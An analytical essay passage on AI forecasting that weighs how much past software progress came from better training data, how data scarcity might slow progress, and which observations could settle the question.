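Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could raise post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take them from the top of the table to the bottom in a year. A forecaster who calculated v from total compute in 2024 and 2025 would therefore have found a value far above 1 that could not last. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth could continue for little more than another year. Once post-training dominates the budget, v depends on whether a tenfold increase still yields as large a gain as before. Epoch AI calls its figures rough because they come from limited data and vary between benchmarks.

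That variation suggests that RL does not improve performance equally on all tasks. Raschka says that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training teaches it to use that knowledge. Pachocki of OpenAI similarly says that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss on text. If this is right, RL helps most when a model already has the knowledge a task requires but uses it badly, and more RL would not teach it facts or skills missing from both its training text and its practice tasks.

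The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows how much RL can do on its own. Mowshowitz infers from the nearly equal losses that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. These abilities are broad, so some transfer must have taken place. But developers had also trained the models heavily on code and on tasks with checkable answers. A strong test of transfer would measure skills unlike any in the RL environments. Transfer has limits, as Patel illustrates with his video editor, whose job GPT-6 still cannot do.

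Letting a model think longer takes no training data. If ten times the reasoning compute helps as much as ten times the training compute, as Epoch AI guessed in 2024, v would be close to 1, though the extra compute would be needed again for every answer. Companies already divide their chips between pre-training, post-training and serving users, and Transformer cites an estimate that serving users takes 44% of OpenAI's compute.

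### The values of v that the evidence allows

A single figure for v would mislead because its range differs so much between kinds of work. The estimates in this table are judgements for the next one to two orders of magnitude of compute. The delays come from the delay formula, assuming current growth rates and a milestone 3.5 orders of magnitude past the cap.

| Kind of work | Plausible v | Delay |
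|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and other work that a computer can check | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 2 months |
| Writing, answering questions and other work that the web covers well | 0.3 to 0.85 | 2 to 10 months |
| Skills that people have not recorded, or that need slow feedback from the real world | 0 to 0.3 | 10 to 17 months |

For checkable work, v could briefly exceed 1 again if developers find another method that takes little compute, like the one behind reasoning models. For work that the web covers, the upper figure comes from the calculation for repeated text, and the lower figure is for a developer that has already used about half the gain from repetition. Better recipes and rewritten web pages could raise it, though researchers have tested both mainly on small models.

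The bottom row has the weakest evidence. Repeating or rewriting text cannot add a skill that the text lacks, and RL needs a way to score attempts. Some transfer from other skills is likely, so the range does not stop at zero. The delays in that row may also be too short, because they are based on software continuing to improve tenfold a year for every kind of work. For unrecorded skills, much of that improvement may have depended on new data.

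## How much past software progress was better data, and whether it can still be bought

Estimates of software progress include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, although most researchers call the total "algorithmic progress". The usual measure, the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, does not separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much of the yearly gain depended on data.

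Epoch AI gives a reason to suspect that better data accounts for much of past software progress. Its best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

### What researchers count as algorithmic progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then fitted the equation

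capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from a given proportional increase in compute, and b covers everything else that makes one model better than another with the same compute. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because the models in each family share the same algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

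A developer can raise b with better data or better algorithms, and the equation doesn't separate the two. The estimate also depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models imply fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold.

Researchers may also leave out the compute that went into making the data. When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, they usually count only the small model's training compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which used 3% of the training compute of a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities. Anyone who already has BERT can make that saving, but the 3% figure is a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach that level from nothing.

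The same thing happens with synthetic text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to paraphrase each document up to 16 times, then trained models with between 14 million and 600 million parameters. It left the paraphrasing out of its compute totals because paraphrasing can run separately from training. At the usual rates of 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on it, writing one token took about 3.4 billion FLOP, while training on it took 3.6 billion for the largest model and about 84 million for the smallest. Leaving out the paraphrasing is reasonable in a study of how well paraphrases work, but anyone who used these runs to measure software progress would be counting compute moved into paraphrasing as an efficiency gain.

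Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, those trained on a larger model's output, to avoid leaving out the larger model's compute. According to Epoch AI, studies that try to exclude both distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so missing compute can't fully explain the measured speed. Agreement between estimates offers little reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the halving time of compute requirements at six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

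### Attempts to separate data from algorithms

One way to estimate data's share is to add up what algorithms contributed and see what is left. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They removed techniques from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. A model with all the techniques they tested needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design they used as a baseline, well short of the 21.7-fold saving they would have got by multiplying the separate savings.

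Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, and from replacing the scaling rule of Kaplan and colleagues with the Chinchilla rule. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. They estimated that, at 2023 compute levels, the first change cut the compute needed 352-fold, the second 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. That leaves a gap of 6.5-fold, which they said could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation.

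If data explained the entire gap, it would account for about 19% of the 22,000-fold gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets. They estimated from other studies that data contributed a gain of threefold or less, but left this out of the total because they considered it too uncertain.

Their method would miss much of what better data does because they judged models by loss. After training on thousands of worked mathematics problems, a model may be far better at mathematics but no better at predicting ordinary web pages. Fogelson has since written in an online discussion that the paper does not claim that data must fill the gap, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. The total also depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters.

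Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most past software progress came from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs much better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. He adds that Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. If he is right, some of the measured progress reflects the choice of tests as well as the quality of the data.

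Millidge called his evidence "just vibes", and the example can't settle the question because Qwen3 had more data as well as better data. As a cleaner test, he proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment close to the one he described. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered version of a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Losses can't be compared across datasets, so they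 scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year respectively. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold a year, well below the 1.87-fold from multiplying the two rates. Over six years, the joint saving is about 15-fold instead of 44-fold.

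Data's share therefore depends on which change gets credit first. Crediting the new data first gives it the full 12-fold compute saving and leaves 1.25-fold for the recipe, so data's share is about 92% in orders of magnitude. Crediting the recipe first leaves about fourfold for data, a share of about 52%. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But additive effects on test scores do not imply that the compute savings multiply.

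The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This did not surprise Patel and Han, since their tests used ordinary English prose. A coding test might have reversed the order. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes the same connection using a larger comparison of over 500 models of similar design, trained on 11 datasets, with fitted results covering 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP.

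Patel and Han doubted that their result carries over to frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful data selection, while a large one can make use of lower-quality text. Much research on model design also went into making very large runs possible, which doesn't visibly reduce the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP. Both points suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of progress at the frontier. But the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written examples, which would raise the share. About half is a defensible working figure for data's share of all software progress, but the evidence is also consistent with a much lower or higher one.

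### The growth that remains if data stops improving

Suppose software efficiency triples each year and data accounts for half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Tripling is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so data and algorithms contribute 0.24 each, or a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. If data stopped improving, the developer would keep all its past gains, but efficiency would grow only 1.73-fold a year. A tenfold gain would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

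Total progress would slow less than software progress, because compute would still be growing. With training compute growing fivefold a year, growth in effective compute would fall from 1.18 to 0.94 orders of magnitude a year, and a milestone 3.5 orders of magnitude away would arrive about nine months later. In a software intelligence explosion, compute grows too little to offset much of the loss, and r would halve if research effort grew as before.

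The table applies the same calculation to the shares from the two experiments.

| Data's share of past software gains | Basis for the share | Yearly gain left if the total was 3-fold | Yearly gain left if the total was 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | Data explains all of the 6.5-fold gap | 2.4-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 52% | Old and new data crossed with old and new recipes, recipe credited first | 1.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
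| 92% | The same experiment, data credited first | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |

These shares come from small pre-training experiments, but the tenfold total also covers post-training, for which nobody has published a similar breakdown. A complete halt in data progress is an extreme assumption. For a forecast, it matters more whether developers can keep up the past rate of progress, and at what price.

### Spending on data compared with spending on compute

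Most of the data gains that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better data from the same web crawl. Developers can filter a fixed collection only so far, so these gains will eventually run out. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that AI researchers could speed up filtering, because they can train models on different selections and compare the results. Faster filtering would help a software explosion at first, but it would use up the remaining gains sooner.

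Companies increasingly pay for data that the web doesn't contain. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and notes that the labelling company Scale AI has moved from crowd workers to experts with credentials. RL environments also take a lot of labour. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, people have to build most of the tasks from scratch, and developers now want them for fields such as health care and financial modelling.

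Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, against tens of billions for compute. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and its rival Surge AI each had around $1 billion in revenue in 2025, most of it from the large AI companies as far as he could tell. These figures are rough and hard to check against the companies' accounts. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai has categories for R&D compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, but none for data.

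Compute budgets are better documented. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

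If Anthropic spent $2 billion a year on outside data, that would be about a sixth of its current spending on research compute. The same amount would be 4% of OpenAI's total compute bill.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, an online post by ddkang, estimates that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, but it counts only the compute used to train the frontier models that companies released. Epoch AI found that such final training runs are a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that share is a tenth, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed in one calculation, labelling cost about 31% as much as research compute. That is higher than the other figures suggest, but still well below the cost of compute.

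The same post estimates that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. No budget could keep growing at that rate, so the estimate is a poor guide to future spending. Millidge's guess that spending on data, like spending on compute, grows three- to fourfold a year is more plausible, though he had little data to support it.

Developers also use compute to create data. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of compute. Applying that share to Anthropic's figures gives $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion in half a year, depending on whether it refers to research compute or all compute. A company may therefore spend as much on generating data as on buying it. Generated data helps most where a computer can check the result, so the remaining question is mostly whether developers can still buy better data for work that needs human judgement.

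Companies behind the frontier can train on the output of the leading models, which is a cheaper option. Transformer reports that this can multiply a smaller company's compute severalfold, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it without permission. Companies that do this could keep recording large efficiency gains after the leaders had run short of good data. A forecaster who averages over all developers would then overestimate progress at the frontier.

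### The supply of experts

Even if data produces about half of software gains and costs a fraction as much as compute, past gains are weak evidence of what the next dollar spent on data would buy, and there may not be enough good data for sale. Peter McIntyre, the environment builder who told Transformer how few top red-teamers there are to hire, also warned that developers who expand too quickly will "just produce slop". His company sells environments, but his warning casts doubt on its own ability to expand and is consistent with SemiAnalysis's account of how much work each task takes.

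A rough calculation shows why the supply of good data would grow more slowly than a company's rapidly rising budget for it. At $200 an hour, $2 billion buys 10 million hours of work, about what 5,000 people do full-time in a year. If spending tripled every year for four years at the same hourly rate, the company would need about 400,000 people. It might find that many competent programmers, teachers or accountants around the world, but not that many leading specialists in computer security or chip design. It would have to pay each specialist much more or accept weaker examples.

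Using each expert's time better can make up for some of this. For example, an expert who writes an automatically scored task gives a model far more practice than one who writes a single solution. Recording experts while they do their normal jobs would take even less of their time, but Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

Companies can also get training data from their customers. SemiAnalysis describes how Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI coding tools, selected useful data from their users and trained competitive models without the resources of a large AI developer. This supply grows with the number of users, and the company doesn't have to hire anyone to produce it. However, people mostly use AI for work it already does fairly well. A coding company collects plenty of examples of programming but hardly any of nursing or factory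 maintenance, where developers have the least data.

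## Which observations would settle the question

Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They were roughly right about demand but underestimated supply. They counted only 10 trillion tokens of good text, and by 2025 the largest disclosed training sets were about four times that size. By the Chinchilla rule, 10 trillion tokens support a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecast that capped training runs there would have been wrong within two years, because the largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

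It is too early to judge the accuracy of the 2024 revision, which moved the median date to 2028. If the largest training sets grew from 10 trillion tokens by a factor of 2.4 each year, they would reach about 58 trillion in 2026. That is somewhat above the largest disclosed sets, but several leading companies publish no figure.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

AI advanced faster than Cotra forecast, the opposite of the error that worries about data would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters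 of that gap. The rest came from physical compute, partly because developers lengthened their training runs, a change her model ignored.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on the ImageNet study that gave a halving time of 16 months, but slowed that rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Her 30% a year corresponds to a halving every 2.6 years.

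Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of benchmark, since researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on ImageNet. Its retrospective doesn't mention data, which may be part of the explanation. On ImageNet, where the data stayed fixed, efficiency rose 1.68-fold a year, against about threefold for language models. If better data supplied half of that threefold gain on a log scale, algorithms alone supplied 1.73-fold, close to the ImageNet rate. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate of one half is very uncertain. If it isn't, leaving out better data made the Bio Anchors forecast too slow, and a penalty for scarce data would have increased the error.

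Forecasters from the same period rarely made predictions about data, so there is no rival forecast to score. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters. The relevant questions covered chip prices, spending and efficiency on ImageNet, but not data.

Bio Anchors also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for variables such as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who uses one fixed penalty for data limits makes the same mistake.

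### The capabilities index since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, although its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

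Later checks mostly confirm the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the index, on time horizons and on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up.

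In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Globaia, which charts the index, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the top model in November 2026, with a score of 174. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the frontier gained 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 a year. This faster growth may be temporary, and Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

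The online essay *General capability* gives a more basic reason for caution. The size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so a gain of 15 points a year is not necessarily twice the improvement of 8. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two with the highest index scores, met its standard for employees.

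### Why faster progress does not show that data is harmless

A measured growth rate combines the harm from a data shortage with the gains from whatever developers did about it. Suppose an index had been rising 8 points a year, then a shortage of good text removed 3 and reinforcement learning added 10. The index would now rise 15 points a year, the same as if text had stayed plentiful and reinforcement learning had added 7. Davidson thinks something like this happened in 2025, when new methods hid the slowdown from limited text.

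Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, no faster than the frontier did before 2024. This is weak support for his view, because these models are a poor control group. Developers put their best work into reasoning models, and pre-training compute barely grew for much of the period.

Because reinforcement learning generates much of its own training data, the acceleration also suggests that new data is valuable wherever developers can produce it cheaply. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other work may not have sped up as much. Forecasters who leave data limits out can argue that developers found a substitute for existing data when they needed one, while those who add a penalty for data limits can argue that developers found one only for checkable work.

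### Six tests

The table gives observations on which the two kinds of forecast should differ. The predictions extrapolate from the rates and experiments described earlier, and the dates are rough judgements.

| Observation | Forecast that omits data | Forecast with a data penalty | Who could measure it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pre-training run with 100 times the compute on nearly the same text | Performs like a run close to 100 times as large | Performs like a run at most about 18 times as large | AI companies | 2029 or later |
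| Old and new datasets crossed with old and new algorithms, repeated each year | New data keeps cutting the compute needed by about 1.5-fold a year | The gain from new data shrinks towards nothing | Universities and developers of open models | 2028 |
| Progress in fields for which nobody has built RL environments | About as fast as in mathematics and coding | Less than half as fast | Independent testers, with companies' help | End of 2027 |
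| Number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill | Falls about as fast as compute requirements, 3- to 10-fold a year | Stays nearly flat | Universities for open models, companies for the rest | 2028 |
| Spending on data as a share of spending on research compute | Stays about level | Rises, along with the price of each task | AI companies and their auditors | 2027, if accounts list data separately |
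| Pace of research done by AI, especially on techniques absent from human writing | Keeps accelerating | Levels off as new techniques replace documented ones | AI companies and evaluators they admit | End of 2027 |

The predictions in the first column assume that data keeps improving as it has in the past, because a model without a data term implies this. A forecaster could omit data and still doubt one of these predictions, but would then need another reason to expect the old trend to continue.

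### Tests that outsiders can run

A university could afford the crossed test. Patel and Han ran theirs with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Training one model with 10^22 FLOP would take about 5,600 hours on a chip that does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and would cost roughly $14,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Testing all sixteen combinations of four datasets and four training recipes would cost about $220,000.

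The trend over several years would be more useful than another single estimate of data's share. If filtering and synthetic text continue to improve at the past rate, and the algorithm is held fixed, two more years of public datasets should cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3. A much smaller gain would mean that public data is running out of easy improvements, but it would not rule out better private data.

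Even a 10^22 run is small, so Patel and Han's caution about scale still applies. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

Testing transfer takes more care, because a company may have trained on a field without saying so. An open developer could avoid this by building RL environments for, say, mathematics, coding and law, but not accounting. Testers would then track accounting scores as training continued. In Epoch AI's figures, models without reasoning improved at 6/14, or about 43%, of the frontier's rate. Transfer could reasonably be called weak if accounting scores rose at less than that share of the rate in the trained fields. The test questions would have to be private, and the scores would need room to keep rising in both the trained fields and accounting.

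To test whether sample efficiency is improving, researchers could invent a programming language that isn't on the web, teach it to models from successive years, and record how many examples each model needs to pass 80% of a fixed set of programming tasks. According to Forethought, models already learn far more efficiently from material in their context than from training, so the researchers should measure both kinds of learning. They should also train small models from scratch, because a later model may learn faster only because it already knows more languages.

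Davidson's figures imply that today's models need 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person. That gap would close in 10 to 13 years if it shrank threefold a year, or in five or six years if it shrank tenfold a year. A forecaster who expects better training to produce human-level sample efficiency by 2030 must therefore assume faster progress than either rate, perhaps from a software intelligence explosion. Learning from context might also make up much of the difference.

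Outsiders can look for some effects of AI research in public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined discoveries over time in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of an acceleration. Results in all three fields are fairly easy to check, so adding a field with slow feedback, such as drug development, would make the analysis more informative about data limits.

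### Tests that depend on companies' records

Only a few companies can run the very large pre-training test, and it has to be larger than most people would expect. The repetition experiments imply that a run with ten times the compute and no new text should perform like one with at least four times the compute and enough new text. That result would fit a forecast of a mild penalty for repeating text, and it would be only weak evidence against a forecast of no penalty. The simple recipe for repeated text stops helping after roughly 30 times the compute, when the run performs like one with about 18 times the compute and enough new text. The two forecasts differ clearly at 100 times the compute, which would take nearly three years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

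To interpret such a run, outsiders would need to know its compute, the number of distinct tokens, how many times each was used in training, and the model's loss on fresh text. OpenAI has published losses without the other figures. If the result were disappointing, outsiders would also need a comparison run with more text, because poor engineering can look like a data shortage.

Data budgets have a similar problem. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies spent far more on compute than on data, and that they expected this to reverse if data became a bottleneck. It has not reversed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending grows fourfold a year. If Anthropic spends $2 billion a year on data, that is about 5% of its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure. Even if that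 percentage doubled every year, data spending would take more than four years to catch up. A rising percentage would therefore be a better early sign of a bottleneck than a reversal.

A company may spend more on data because good examples have become scarce, or because it has found a way to buy very useful ones cheaply. Prices for comparable items, such as an hour of a security expert's time or an environment of fixed difficulty, would show which explanation is right.

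The test of AI-run research is the most important for takeoff and the hardest for outsiders to observe. A company could give its AI two sets of equally difficult research tasks, one based on the Transformer and the other on a private design that no public text describes. If the AI succeeds more often on the first set but the gap shrinks with each new model, the company is learning to overcome the lack of human writing. If the gap grows as private techniques accumulate, Davidson's paradigm tax is larger than he expects.

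Published reports don't contain that comparison. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and its wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see. METR later had better access, but according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

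### Results that would leave both sides standing

A continuation of the current trend on the capabilities index would settle little, because each side already has an explanation for it. Further success in coding would also settle little, because even forecasters who worry about data limits expect little trouble there.

If a crossed test showed that data accounted for half of software progress, the main disagreement would also remain open. One forecaster would conclude that half of that progress depends on a scarce input, and another that developers have been good at improving that input. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to repeat the test and see whether the gain from new data continues or fades.

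Slower progress at an AI company would be equally hard to interpret. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 a year since then, on Anthropic's version of the index. Including other companies' models reduced the estimated speedup from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. If the rate later returned to 15, the cause might be a shortage of data or chips, a deliberate slowdown, or the end of a one-time gain. Attributing the change to data would require more evidence, such as slower progress on new techniques while progress on documented ones continued.

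If transfer proves strong but sample efficiency stays flat, the answer would differ by milestone. AI could automate research without a data delay and still need a great deal of new data to automate the rest of the economy.

### What forecasters say would change their minds

Davidson is the most specific about data. Poor transfer from RL environments would change his date for AI that can do AI research. To judge the explosion itself, he looks at whether software progress has kept its pace in fields where data is already near the human-quality ceiling. The acceleration in mathematics is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about fields without checkable answers.

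The AI Futures Project has changed its dates mostly because of evidence about research speed. In December 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier one, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point. In November 2026, it moved its dates earlier after METR's report. Three months before, even its most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR reported. All six of the group's authors now expect an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, according to Globaia.

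Their model predicts that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier pace if the recent speedup was a one-time jump, and four to five if AI progress is speeding itself up. At 15 points a year, that means a gain of either 30 points or 60 to 75 on Anthropic's version of the index. The difference is large enough to see despite the index's faults, unless the benchmarks run out of hard questions first. Globaia also reports an estimate that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 rather than 2027 if a single larger training run caused the jump and the true speedup is only 1.2- to 1.5-fold.

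METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the following 12 months in algorithms, compute or data, but warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it might be missing some. If a data shortage clearly slows the company before November 2027, METR will have been wrong, and forecasts that rely on its report should move later.
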